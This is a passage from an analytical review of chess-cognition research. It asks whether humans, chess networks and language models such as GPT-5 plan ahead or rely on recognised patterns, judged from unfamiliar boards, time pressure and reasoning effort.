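The simulated player finds a move in the position on the board by recognising a chunk or template or, more slowly, by using rules of thumb. Making the move in the "mind's eye" takes two seconds. The player then looks at the imagined position, finds a reply in the same way, and continues as the mental picture fades. The line ends when the picture is too blurred, no further move comes to mind, or the player has reached an evaluation, which takes ten seconds if it comes from rules of thumb.

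Even if the simulated player found every move in a line by recognition, it would still be working out future positions and evaluating them. It may therefore be a mistake to treat recognition and planning as alternatives in strong players.

The model also implies that planners should get worse in unfamiliar positions. Without familiar patterns, more moves and evaluations have to come from the slow rules of thumb, and the player's mental picture of the board fades while they work them out. The player is still planning, but less efficiently. This matters for the AI experiments below, which often treat a drop in performance as a sign that the AI was relying on memory.

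### What recall leaves open

Recall tests show what a player has stored but not how the player uses it. Someone with 100,000 chunks might play the first move that comes to mind or calculate for half an hour.

Holding and Reynolds tried to separate recognition from search in 1982 with partly randomised positions. Players from novice to expert saw each position for eight seconds, tried to rebuild it, and later had a few minutes to choose a move. The stronger players didn't remember the positions any better, but they chose better moves. This looks like evidence for search, since the stronger players had no advantage in recognising the positions.

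Gobet and Simon reply that the memory test covered only the starting position. A few moves into a line, pieces have moved or left the board, and the imagined position may contain patterns that the original didn't. Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment in 1999 and added another memory test after the players had chosen their moves. This time the stronger players did remember more. Schultetus and Charness concluded that those players had formed new patterns while thinking that helped them find better moves. But the stronger players may equally have remembered more because they analysed the position better.

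Strong players keep some of their advantage on boards they don't recognise at first sight, but they don't find such boards easy. Gobet and Charness describe a 1998 study of blindfold chess by Saariluoma and Kalakoski, in which players found tactical combinations harder to solve when the surrounding position was random.

### Experts outside their openings

A less extreme test is to give experts normal positions from openings they don't play. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested players who specialised in different openings. Each player recalled positions and solved problems from inside and outside their speciality, so the comparison didn't depend on finding two groups of equal skill.

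In their speciality, players performed about as well as people one standard deviation (200 Elo points) stronger. Chassy and Gobet (2011) similarly write in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that a grandmaster who leaves familiar openings plays like a master.

The players also considered fewer moves in familiar openings than in unfamiliar ones, but looked further ahead. This makes sense if recognition narrows the choice of moves, as assumed in SEARCH. A researcher who measured only depth would miss the wider search in unfamiliar openings and might conclude that the players planned less there.

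Part of the advantage must also come from moves players know by heart. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games with a database of known openings and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They describe this knowledge as "compiled search", because earlier players worked out the moves and later ones only have to learn them. Ruoss and colleagues' "amortized planning" is much the same idea.

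### A chess network on strange boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights) on data from Ruoss and colleagues. It learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move and plays without search. The team removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, such as those where one side has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions do occur in real games.

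They tested the network on these boards, on Chess960 starting positions, and on extreme boards of their own. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The extreme boards have 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks against a lone black king.

| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | In Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
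| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Familiar test positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The network learned to apply the rules to new positions. It made an illegal move on only 4 of the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time by moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack.

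The network's move quality is harder to judge from this table. The two sets of puzzles are the fairest comparison, because both come from the same website and nearly always have one correct move. The network's accuracy fell by less than three points on the unfamiliar puzzles. That is a good result, but many of these boards differ from normal ones only by an extra queen or an odd pair of bishops.

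The scores in the other rows depend heavily on how many good moves there are. In a Chess960 starting position, the network and Stockfish both choose from about a dozen moves, so choosing at random would land in the top ten about 83 per cent of the time. The network's 88.8 per cent is barely better. On the knights-and-rooks boards, White is so far ahead that many moves should win, so disagreeing with Stockfish may not hurt White's chances. The score there is only 2 per cent, but it doesn't measure how bad the moves were.

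Full games are more informative. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Measured against the average rating of the five engines, it went from about 105 points above to about 132 below, a drop of nearly 240 points. (It came last in Horde, a variant with a different objective, which is more a test of goals.)

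On the chess website Lichess, where the network played people and other programs, its rating was about the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because they couldn't control who played the network. Still, the network's apparent weakness in Chess960 depends on its opponents.

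The network's 240-point drop is also close to the 200 points that human experts lose outside their openings. The comparison is rough, since Chess960 is a bigger change than an unfamiliar opening and the ratings come from different kinds of test. But human experts plan and still play worse in unfamiliar positions, so the network's drop alone can't show that it doesn't plan.

### Concepts and puzzles

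In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues built. They trained *probes*, simple models that read a piece of information from a network's internal activity, to detect six ideas from chess books, such as control of the centre or a knight on a strong outpost. One type of probe detected knight outposts with 84 per cent accuracy in standard chess but only 72 per cent in Chess960.

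Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. They describe the overall loss of accuracy as 10 to 20 per cent, but their results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points.

I don't think the result supports their conclusion. The researchers trained these probes only on standard positions, so the probes may have failed in Chess960 even if the network still represented the concepts. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better for knight outposts, but the researchers had only 240 such positions. They also didn't test whether the network chooses worse moves when a probe fails to find a concept.

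In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), Tang built KinGPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters, and trained it on 13 million chess puzzle positions and their solutions. KinGPT found the right move in 82 per cent of the positions in a set of checkmate puzzles, compared with 28 per cent for ChessGPT, a chess-trained language model with 3 billion parameters. Adding positions from full games to KinGPT's training data raised its score to 85 per cent.

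Another version of KinGPT trained only on Stockfish's games against weaker versions of itself. It found the right move in just 2 per cent of the same puzzle positions and produced a legal move in only 28 per cent. Tang takes this as evidence that the type of training position matters a great deal. Tang may be right, but this version trained on only about 55,000 different positions, and the puzzle version had roughly 240 times as many, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of a much smaller training set.

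Tang argues that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. His results are a good reason not to treat puzzle scores as proof of understanding, since KinGPT, a tiny model, does so well on them. But its success doesn't show how it finds its moves, and it might have learned some look-ahead.

### Language models on random boards

The most direct counterpart to Chase and Simon's random boards comes from Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They asked general-purpose language models for the best move in 1,500 positions, divided equally into three types:

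- *Familiar* positions are openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- *Near* positions come from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start, leaving out any position in the database.
- *Random* positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Pleiss and colleagues measured *centipawn loss*, a chess engine's estimate of how much a move worsens the position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves the maximum. They tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at two levels of reasoning effort.

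| GPT-5 | Familiar | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning: average centipawn loss | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Minimal reasoning: illegal moves (%) | 3 | 21 | 65 |
| Moderate reasoning: average centipawn loss | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Moderate reasoning: illegal moves (%) | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |

Two newer models showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of familiar positions and 52 per cent of random ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2 per cent and 72 per cent. Pleiss and colleagues collected these answers in March 2026 and didn't test either model with more reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

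Claude's result is also partly due to the scoring. The instructions asked for a move and a short explanation in a fixed format, with a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude began by writing out its reasoning and ran out of space. Pleiss and colleagues counted any answer without a legal move as an illegal move. Claude had broken the instructions, but penalising it for writing out its reasoning is awkward in a study of reasoning. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's rate of illegal moves in random positions was 54 per cent, which is still very high.

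### Does worse play mean no planning?

Pleiss and colleagues argue that patterns help only in positions they fit, while calculation should work on any board. If a model plays well in familiar positions and badly in random ones, it was probably relying on what it had memorised. They admit that move quality is inconclusive evidence, because random positions may be harder.

Their comparison with Leela shows this problem. They let Leela search for two seconds per position, so it was certainly planning. Its average loss was 4 centipawns in the easiest set and 54 in the hardest, almost 14 times as much. GPT-5's loss with minimal reasoning was about 15 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones. By this ratio alone, Leela would look almost as dependent on memory as GPT-5.

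The ratio is also a poor measure because it can rise even when a model improves. Moderate reasoning made GPT-5 much better in all three types of position, but its ratio rose to about 31 because its loss in familiar positions had become so small. The higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that reasoning made the model worse at handling unfamiliar positions.

Leela still plays far better than GPT-5 on random boards. But its policy and value networks also learned from normal games, so they should guide its search less well when the pieces are in unusual places. SEARCH implies the same for people, so some drop in playing strength is normal even for a player that searches.

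#### Illegal moves

Pleiss and colleagues think the illegal moves are stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A player who knows them might need more time in an unfamiliar position but shouldn't break them more often. They cite an experiment in which people looked for checks on boards that used unfamiliar letters for the pieces. People took longer, but their error rate stayed below 1 per cent.

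However, the rules don't come up equally often in the two sets of positions. The side to move was in check in 54 per cent of the random positions but only 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which makes most otherwise normal moves illegal. A model that tends to overlook checks would therefore make few illegal moves in familiar positions and many in random ones, even if unfamiliarity had no effect on it.

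This accounts for almost all the illegal moves GPT-5 made with moderate reasoning. It made an illegal move in 22 per cent of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9 per cent of the others. But even when GPT-4o, an older model, was not in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 33 per cent in near positions to 52 per cent in random ones. Unfamiliar boards seem to make some models worse at following the rules, though the effect is smaller than in the headline figures.

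#### What the extra reasoning did

GPT-5 used far more tokens when the position was unfamiliar. With moderate reasoning, it used about 3,400 per familiar position, 11,800 per near position and 17,000 per random one. The extra reasoning cut its loss by about 83 per cent in familiar positions, 84 per cent in near positions and 66 per cent in random ones.

Pleiss and colleagues point out that each token brought a smaller proportional improvement in random positions, and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. But measured in centipawns, the improvement was 46 in familiar positions, 371 in near ones and 551 in random ones, so reasoning helped most where memory should have helped least. Neither measure is obviously the right one.

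Pleiss and colleagues found that, with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 played no better in random positions than a player choosing legal moves at random, even when they excluded its illegal moves. Looking just one or two plies ahead should have produced better moves, because the model would have avoided giving away pieces for nothing. So GPT-5 probably did little effective planning in those positions, although it may also have lost track of where the pieces were.

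With moderate reasoning, the average loss from GPT-5's legal moves fell from 537 to 186 centipawns. This is a large improvement, although the two averages cover different positions because the model made fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more. GPT-5 is very unlikely to have memorised these boards. The simplest explanation is that it worked out some of the consequences of its moves, but it could also have used the extra text to keep track of the pieces and apply rules of thumb.

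### What would make the test fair?

Researchers should test human players on Pleiss and colleagues' random boards. Nobody has done this yet, so we don't know how much worse a master or a club player would do on them. Studies by Holding and Reynolds and by Schultetus and Charness suggest that strong players would keep some of their advantage, but they used different positions and didn't compare people with AI models. Researchers should also vary the time limit, because someone who needs ten minutes instead of two may still be planning well.

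The familiar and unfamiliar positions should be equally difficult. Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare positions that could arise in a real game and matching them to the familiar ones for material and number of legal moves. The experimenter should also match how often the player is in check and how much a typical mistake loses. In a well-known opening, a random legal move loses only about one pawn on average, so even a careless player can look good.

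At least one version of the test should also give models a list of the legal moves, to separate trouble with the rules from trouble with choosing a move. Pleiss and colleagues gave each position as a line of letters and numbers. An unusual line may be hard for a language model to read, so trying other formats would help too.

An experimenter could also run Leela's network with and without search on every position. If search greatly reduces the extra loss on strange boards, we would know roughly how much planning can make up for poor recognition. We could then see which version a language model resembles more, but this wouldn't settle whether the model plans, because Leela may look ahead internally even with search off.

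An even better test would change how strange a board looks without changing its solution. The mate in two from the first section needs only the white queen and knight and the black king, rook and two pawns. An experimenter could scatter the other pieces over odd squares where they don't interfere, and the queen sacrifice would still force mate. If a model finds the mate on the normal board but misses it on the strange one, its success depends in some way on where the other pieces stand, since the calculation is the same length.

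Even then, Saariluoma and Kalakoski's study suggests that people would also find the strange version harder. The experimenter would need to compare how much worse models and people each perform on it, and also add positions with the same surroundings but longer or shorter solutions. The player is probably calculating if longer solutions cause many more errors on equally strange boards. If errors depend heavily on strangeness but little on solution length, recognition is the better explanation.

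## How much skill remains when thinking time is cut?

Recognising a familiar pattern is much quicker than calculating a line, which requires the player to imagine each move before looking for the next. Less thinking time should therefore hurt calculation more than recognition, and a player who relies on recognition should play almost as well in a fast game as in a slow one. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly with records of real games, and still disagree about how much skill remains.

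A player has at least two hours for a *classical* game, between 10 minutes and an hour for a *rapid* game, and between 3 and 10 minutes for a *blitz* game. In a typical tournament that means about three minutes per move in classical chess and a few seconds in blitz.

### Masters and a world champion in a hurry

In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared three masters with three class B players in blitz and in games with 90 minutes for 40 moves. The weaker players' moves got worse in blitz, while the masters' moves seemed unaffected. Calderwood and colleagues concluded that calculation plays only a small part in a master's skill.

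Six players is a very small sample, and the grades are doubtful too. Grandmasters judged the moves by eye, and Vidulich and Tsang (2026) point out in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* that their grades failed to separate the masters from the class B players even in the slow games. Going by the ratings, the masters should have won almost every game against the class B players. If a grading scale misses that difference, it could easily miss a decline in the masters' play.

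Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined Garry Kasparov's results from matches he played as world champion against four to eight strong players at once, which left him much less time for each game. His results corresponded to a rating of 2646, compared with his usual 2750. Gobet and Simon considered this a slight drop and took it as evidence that he relied mainly on recognition.

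By the rating formula, a player rated 2646 should score about 35 per cent against one rated 2750, so the drop is noticeable but moderate. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubted that Kasparov would have called it slight. They estimated that losing 100 points would have put him around tenth in the world at the time of the matches, and around sixtieth by 2007. Ranking is a poor measure of the loss because it also depends on how many other players are close to the top.

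The estimate is uncertain. When Gobet later included four more matches, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, only 68 points below his normal rating, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points.

### Is a 36.5 per cent rise in blunders large?

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count blunders in games between top grandmasters. They took six years of games from the Monaco tournament, where the grandmasters played rapid games at an average of less than 30 seconds per move, and blindfold games, without sight of the pieces, at about the same speed. They compared both with classical games between the same players. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

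*Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) later rechecked the Monaco games with a stronger engine and added a second set of games.

| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Chabris and Hearst, 1993–98 games | Jeremic and colleagues, 1993–98 games | Jeremic and colleagues, 2002–07 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 | not checked | not checked |
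| Rapid | 6.85 | 7.21 | 5.84 |
| Blindfold | 7.63 | 9.02 | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst found reliably more blunders in both rapid and blindfold games than in classical ones. They called the effect of faster play substantial and argued that Chase and Simon, and later Gobet and Simon, had underestimated the importance of search.

In an unpublished reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet (2003) argued that the same figures support recognition. Theories based on recognition also predict worse play with less time, so the size of the effect is what matters. Thinking time fell more than sixfold, but blunders rose by only 36.5 per cent, or 0.183 percentage points as a share of all moves. Gobet wrote that if search were the key to chess skill, losing so much time should have done more harm.

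The effect is larger than the figure of 0.183 suggests, because a game contains many moves. Monaco's rapid games in those years lasted about 49 moves per player. At that length, the classical rate gives roughly one blunder every two games, and the rapid rate gives two every three games. A mistake of 1.5 pawns is usually enough to lose, so a grandmaster would notice the difference.

Gobet had better objections. One was that the statistical test treated every move as independent, although one blunder may make the next more likely, and a few players could have made most of the blunders. Another was that the program detected only gross mistakes, whereas strong players often lose through an accumulation of small ones. This second objection weakens his own case, because a count of gross mistakes may miss much of the harm from faster play.

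The recheck doesn't settle the matter because Jeremic and colleagues left out the classical games. Comparing their rapid figure of 7.21 with the old classical figure of 5.02 would mix the effect of less time with that of a better engine. The later games they studied suggest that the effect of fast play can change. They think grandmasters got better at rapid chess because classical games had become shorter after 2000, although the players' average rating had also risen by almost 100 points.

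### What a sixfold cut costs in plies

Gobet assumed that a player who relied on search would suffer badly from losing five-sixths of the time. A short calculation shows why this may be wrong. Suppose a player considers *b* moves in every position and looks *d* plies ahead. The number of positions at the end of the search is

*N* = *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, so *d* = log *N* / log *b*.

If the number of positions is proportional to time, as Gobet assumed, a sixfold cut leaves *N*/6 positions. The new depth is

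log(*N*/6) / log *b* = *d* − log 6 / log *b*.

If a player considers four candidate moves per position, cutting thinking time to one-sixth reduces search depth by log 6 / log 4, or about 1.3 plies. The loss is small because the last ply contains most of the search tree, so leaving it out saves three-quarters of the work.

Losing 1.3 plies causes extra blunders only in positions where the decisive move lies within the lost plies. In the mate in two with Black's queen moved to b7, for example, Black refutes the sacrifice at the fourth ply by capturing the knight. A player who normally sees six plies would still see 4.7 and avoid the mistake, but one who normally sees five would see only 3.7 and fall for it. Even a player who relied entirely on search might therefore blunder only moderately more often.

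Cutting thinking time is more serious for someone who already examines few positions, or nodes. In Campitelli's thesis, a grandmaster analysing one position visited about ten nodes a minute. At that speed, the grandmaster could visit 30 nodes in three minutes and five in half a minute.

| Moves considered per position | Depth with 30 positions | Depth with 5 positions | Plies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
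| 1.5 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In every row the player loses slightly more than half the depth. An engine that searches a million positions would lose only 13 per cent of its depth from the same sixfold cut.

The table also casts doubt on Gobet's claim that highly selective search suffers less when the number of positions falls. A narrower tree goes deeper, but it loses more plies with fewer positions to search. The selective player may still do better, because four plies are enough for many tactical problems, while one ply is enough for hardly any.

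Real players don't search such regular trees. They follow one line a long way, drop another after a single move, and save their time for difficult positions. The calculation is therefore too crude to predict a blunder rate, but it shows that a 36.5 per cent rise is compatible with heavy reliance on search. Gobet wrote that without a quantitative prediction or the blunder rates of weaker players, nobody could say whether the rise was large. That seems a better conclusion than his suggestion that the data directly support recognition.

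### Do stronger players lose less?

Researchers can also test whether the differences between players persist in blitz. If strong players are better mainly because they recognise more patterns, they should keep most of their advantage when nobody has time to calculate. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that blitz tournament results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings, although the players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time.

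This figure is impressive, but it measures how players rank against each other, not how well they play. If blitz made every player 300 points weaker, the order would stay the same and blitz results would still match the ratings perfectly. The players who recognise patterns best may also calculate fastest, in which case they would win in both blitz and slow games.

Van Harreveld and colleagues studied games on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. But the cause may be that fast games contain more accidents, which help the weaker player whatever the stronger one relies on. Burns also predicted that less time would even out results, and that this effect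 would be smaller among stronger players, and confirmed both predictions.

### First thoughts and second thoughts

An experiment with fixed positions measures more directly what thinking adds. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues gave players five minutes for each tactical problem and had them think aloud. They used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the player's final choice.

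Both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836) improved on their first idea, though first ideas were a good guide in easy positions. Vidulich and Tsang report that the stronger players kept their first move 73 per cent of the time in easy positions but only 22 per cent of the time in difficult ones. The weaker players kept theirs 50 per cent of the time in easy positions and 25 per cent in difficult ones.

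In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) gave 34 players 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to decide. Players below master level chose better moves with the extra time, but the ten masters, rated 2506 on average, did not.

This could mean recognition is enough for very strong players. But each saw only four positions, and a master whose first choice already scored well on the five-point scale had little room to improve. Fifteen seconds also allows some search. In Gobet's SEARCH model, making a move in the mind's eye takes two seconds, so a player who recognises each move at once could follow a single line for about seven plies.

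### Twenty grandmasters at two speeds

Vidulich and Tsang used a better sample for comparing classical chess with blitz. In 1998 and 1999, the tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee included both. Twenty grandmasters rated between 2540 and 2812, including Kasparov, played 104 pairs of games against the same opponents at both speeds. They had an average of three minutes per move in the classical games and 7.5 seconds in blitz, a 24-fold cut.

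Vidulich and Tsang counted a move as a "blunder" whenever the engine rated it below its own choice, however small the difference. This addresses Gobet's objection about small mistakes, but it makes their "blunders" much more common than those of Chabris and Hearst.

| | Classical | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Moves worse than the engine's choice (%) | 20 | 27 |
| Average size of these mistakes, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
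| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The average loss per move almost doubled in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. In classical games, winners lost 0.15 pawns per move and losers lost 0.39. The average grandmaster in blitz therefore played about as inaccurately as a grandmaster who lost a classical game.

The study provides good evidence that grandmasters need time to play their best. Vidulich and Tsang also conclude that intuition isn't the main basis of expertise, but their data can't establish this. The study included no weaker players, so it doesn't show whether a grandmaster with 7.5 seconds still plays better than, say, a master with three minutes.

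Play gets worse again at higher speeds. In *Expert Intuition under Time Pressure*, Patrick Burns (2025) compared 200 championship games in which each player had one minute with 200 in which each had 15, and found lower accuracy in the one-minute games. But players in the one-minute games averaged 1.2 seconds per move, so some of their mistakes may come from misreading the board or misplacing a piece in haste, rather than from having less time to calculate.

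### When players choose to think

Blitz players can spend more time on some moves than on others. Suppose a player has five minutes for 40 moves and plays 25 of them in two seconds each. That leaves more than 16 seconds for each of the other 15, which is enough to calculate short lines.

Chang and Lane (2016) argue in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* that players calculate even in speed chess. As Vidulich and Tsang describe the study, blitz players spent considerable time on selected moves, especially the stronger players, whose blunders also tended to involve deeper calculations. Good blitz results therefore don't reflect recognition alone. Less time can also impair recognition, because a player who follows fewer lines imagines fewer positions in which to spot something familiar.

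Vidulich and Tsang saw the same uneven use of time in 11 world championship matches. The players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. They spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40. Their mistakes got worse as the move-40 deadline approached and became less serious immediately afterwards, when they had more time again.

Quick moves were usually better than slow ones, except just before the deadline. The champions could evidently tell when a position needed little thought, and made mistakes when they had to move quickly in positions that needed more. Some quick moves may also have relied on calculation the player did while the opponent was thinking, which the clock doesn't record.

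Because players choose when to think, long thinking times can appear harmful. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals. In classical games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the engine's first choice. The link remained when they accounted for the time left on the clock and several measures of difficulty. They think this is probably because players spend longest on positions they personally find hard, and an engine's measure of difficulty only partly captures this. The result therefore doesn't show that the extra minute made the move worse.

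A fairer comparison holds the position constant. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) found two positions that each occurred more than 12,000 times in online games that started with one to fifteen minutes on the clock. An engine chose the same move after a shallow search and a deep one in the first position, but found a better move with the deep search in the second.

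Of the two positions, players with more time chose better moves only in the one where deeper search helped. Strong players already did quite well there at the fastest setting and improved less than weak ones. People choose which time setting to play, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the study used only two positions. But the design is useful because it lets researchers predict where extra time should help as well as whether it should.

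### Giving a machine less computation

Reducing an AI system's computation is the counterpart of shortening a human player's clock. This is easy with AlphaZero or Leela, since a researcher can limit the search before each move or remove it. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, removing AlphaZero's 400 search simulations per move lowered its rating by 693 points. AlphaZero without search should therefore score only about 2 per cent against the version with search, according to the rating formula.

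This is a far bigger loss than Kasparov's, but he still had some time to think. As a rough comparison, if each doubling of AlphaZero's search added the same number of points, the 693-point gap would come to about 80 points per doubling, and cutting the search to a sixth would lose about 200. Kasparov lost roughly 70 to 100 when facing four to eight opponents. The ratings come from different groups of players, and each doubling usually adds less as the search grows, so AlphaZero's true loss may be smaller. Even if the loss were 200 points, a system that certainly searches could lose five-sixths of its search and remain strong.

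### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues first released their work in early 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The final title, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, omits both the grandmaster claim and the phrase "without search". The network was rated about 600 points higher in blitz games against people than in the tournament against other programs. Time pressure makes human players worse but doesn't affect the network, which does the same computation for each move whether the game is fast or slow. Part of the gap may therefore come from the human players' lack of time.

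Later networks, such as the one in *Chessformer*, also play strong chess in a single pass. A single pass can still involve some thinking, because it consists of many steps. Most of these networks are *transformers*, which process a position through a fixed sequence of layers. In Leela's transformer, each layer updates the information about every square using information from other squares.

Such a network could in principle work through the mate in two layer by layer. An early layer registers which squares the pieces attack. A later layer combines these facts to represent the queen on g8 and the rook's forced capture there. Further layers represent the black king with no free square, then the knight's mate on f7. The final layers raise the probability of the queen move. A trained network needn't divide the work this neatly, but its design allows it to compute the consequences of a move before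 choosing it.

The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, but each layer can process many squares and several possible moves in parallel. Unlike a person, the network can't spend longer on a hard position. Researchers can give it less computation by reading off its top-ranked move after an earlier layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela, but they can't give it more without changing the network or running it repeatedly.

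### Blunders from a clock that takes no time away

A network can reproduce the human response to time pressure without having less time to compute. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate human players, with the state of the clock as part of its input. On 183,426 positions in which a player had been short of time, the model blundered about as often as the players had. When the researchers kept the boards the same but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the model's blunder rate fell to 9 per cent.

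The clock reading was only another input, so the model presumably did the same amount of computation in both cases. It had learned that hurried people make more mistakes, and it imitated this pattern. A researcher who saw only the moves might conclude that the model had run out of time to calculate. Testing an AI system for planning therefore requires changing the computation itself, not just telling the system that time is short.

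### Letting a network wait before it acts

Guez, Mirza and colleagues did change the computation in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, and it helps to work out the consequences of a push before making it.

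The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planner and no separate model of the game's rules. It was *recurrent*, meaning it carried information from one step to the next, and it repeated its internal computation several times before each action.

After training, Guez and colleagues made the network stand still for a few steps at the start of each puzzle while its internal computation continued. It then solved a few per cent more puzzles in a medium-difficulty set. Nothing in the warehouse had changed during the wait, so the improvement came from the extra computation. The effect of extra thinking time is harder to isolate in most of the human studies, because it comes with a different type of game or a different choice by the player.

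Guez and colleagues treated the ability to use extra thinking time as one of several signs of planning, along with good performance on new puzzles and efficient learning. But the network began each puzzle with an empty memory, and it may have used the waiting steps to take in the layout, for example by working out which parts of the warehouse connect. That would improve its actions without any comparison of possible futures.

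### Language models with more or less reasoning

Language models can use more computation on a move by writing more before they answer. In the experiment by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 played much better with moderate reasoning than with minimal reasoning, on both familiar and unfamiliar boards. The model was the same at both settings, so the extra reasoning very probably caused the improvement.

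Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that chose random legal moves. Reasoning models did clearly better than the others, but they had also been trained differently, and it is hard to separate the effect of that training from the effect of thinking longer during play.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using extra computation to search for a move. In one, a search procedure used a language model to propose moves and judge positions. In the other, the model itself wrote out a search tree as text before choosing. Both versions played much better than the same model without search. The extra computation was known to be a search because the researchers had built or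 trained the system to perform one.

Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary reasoning model uses the extra text. It may compare lines, keep track of the pieces, check whether a move is legal, recall advice about the opening, or even make several independent guesses and choose the most common one. All of these can improve its chess, but only comparing lines is planning. A lack of improvement wouldn't rule out planning, since the model may have finished its look-ahead before the extra computation began.

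Reasoning models, like chess players, also set their own thinking time. GPT-5 wrote the most in the positions where it played worst, much as professionals spend longest on moves they often get wrong. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones would therefore mostly measure which positions were difficult for it, so researchers have to compare the same model on the same position with different limits on its reasoning.

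The two positions in the study by Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest a stricter test. Researchers could give a model one set of positions where deeper search changes the best move and another where it doesn't. The sets would be matched for familiarity and for how hard it is to find a legal move. Help with tracking the pieces should improve play about equally in both sets, while planning should help mainly in the first.

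Researchers could then vary the ply at which the decisive move appears. Each further ply should require about four times as much computation from a model that compares four moves at every step, but only one more step from a model that follows a single forced line. Longer combinations also tend to be rarer in training games, so if errors increased with length, researchers would still need to check whether the longer patterns were simply less familiar.

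## Can planning depth be estimated from moves and response times?

Spoken protocols miss whatever players leave unsaid, and cutting thinking time can impair recognition as well as search. Researchers can instead model how a player might search, fit the model to the player's moves, and estimate search depth from the fitted model.

Individual chess players have proved hard to model this precisely. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs et al., 2023) therefore used four-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room to look ahead, but the patterns that matter are simple.

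### How the model chooses a move

The model judges a position by counting features, much as a chess player might count material. Four features are patterns: two adjacent pieces with room to become a four, two separated pieces with the same potential, three pieces that need one more, and a completed four. The other feature is how close the pieces are to the centre. For Black, the value of a position *s* is

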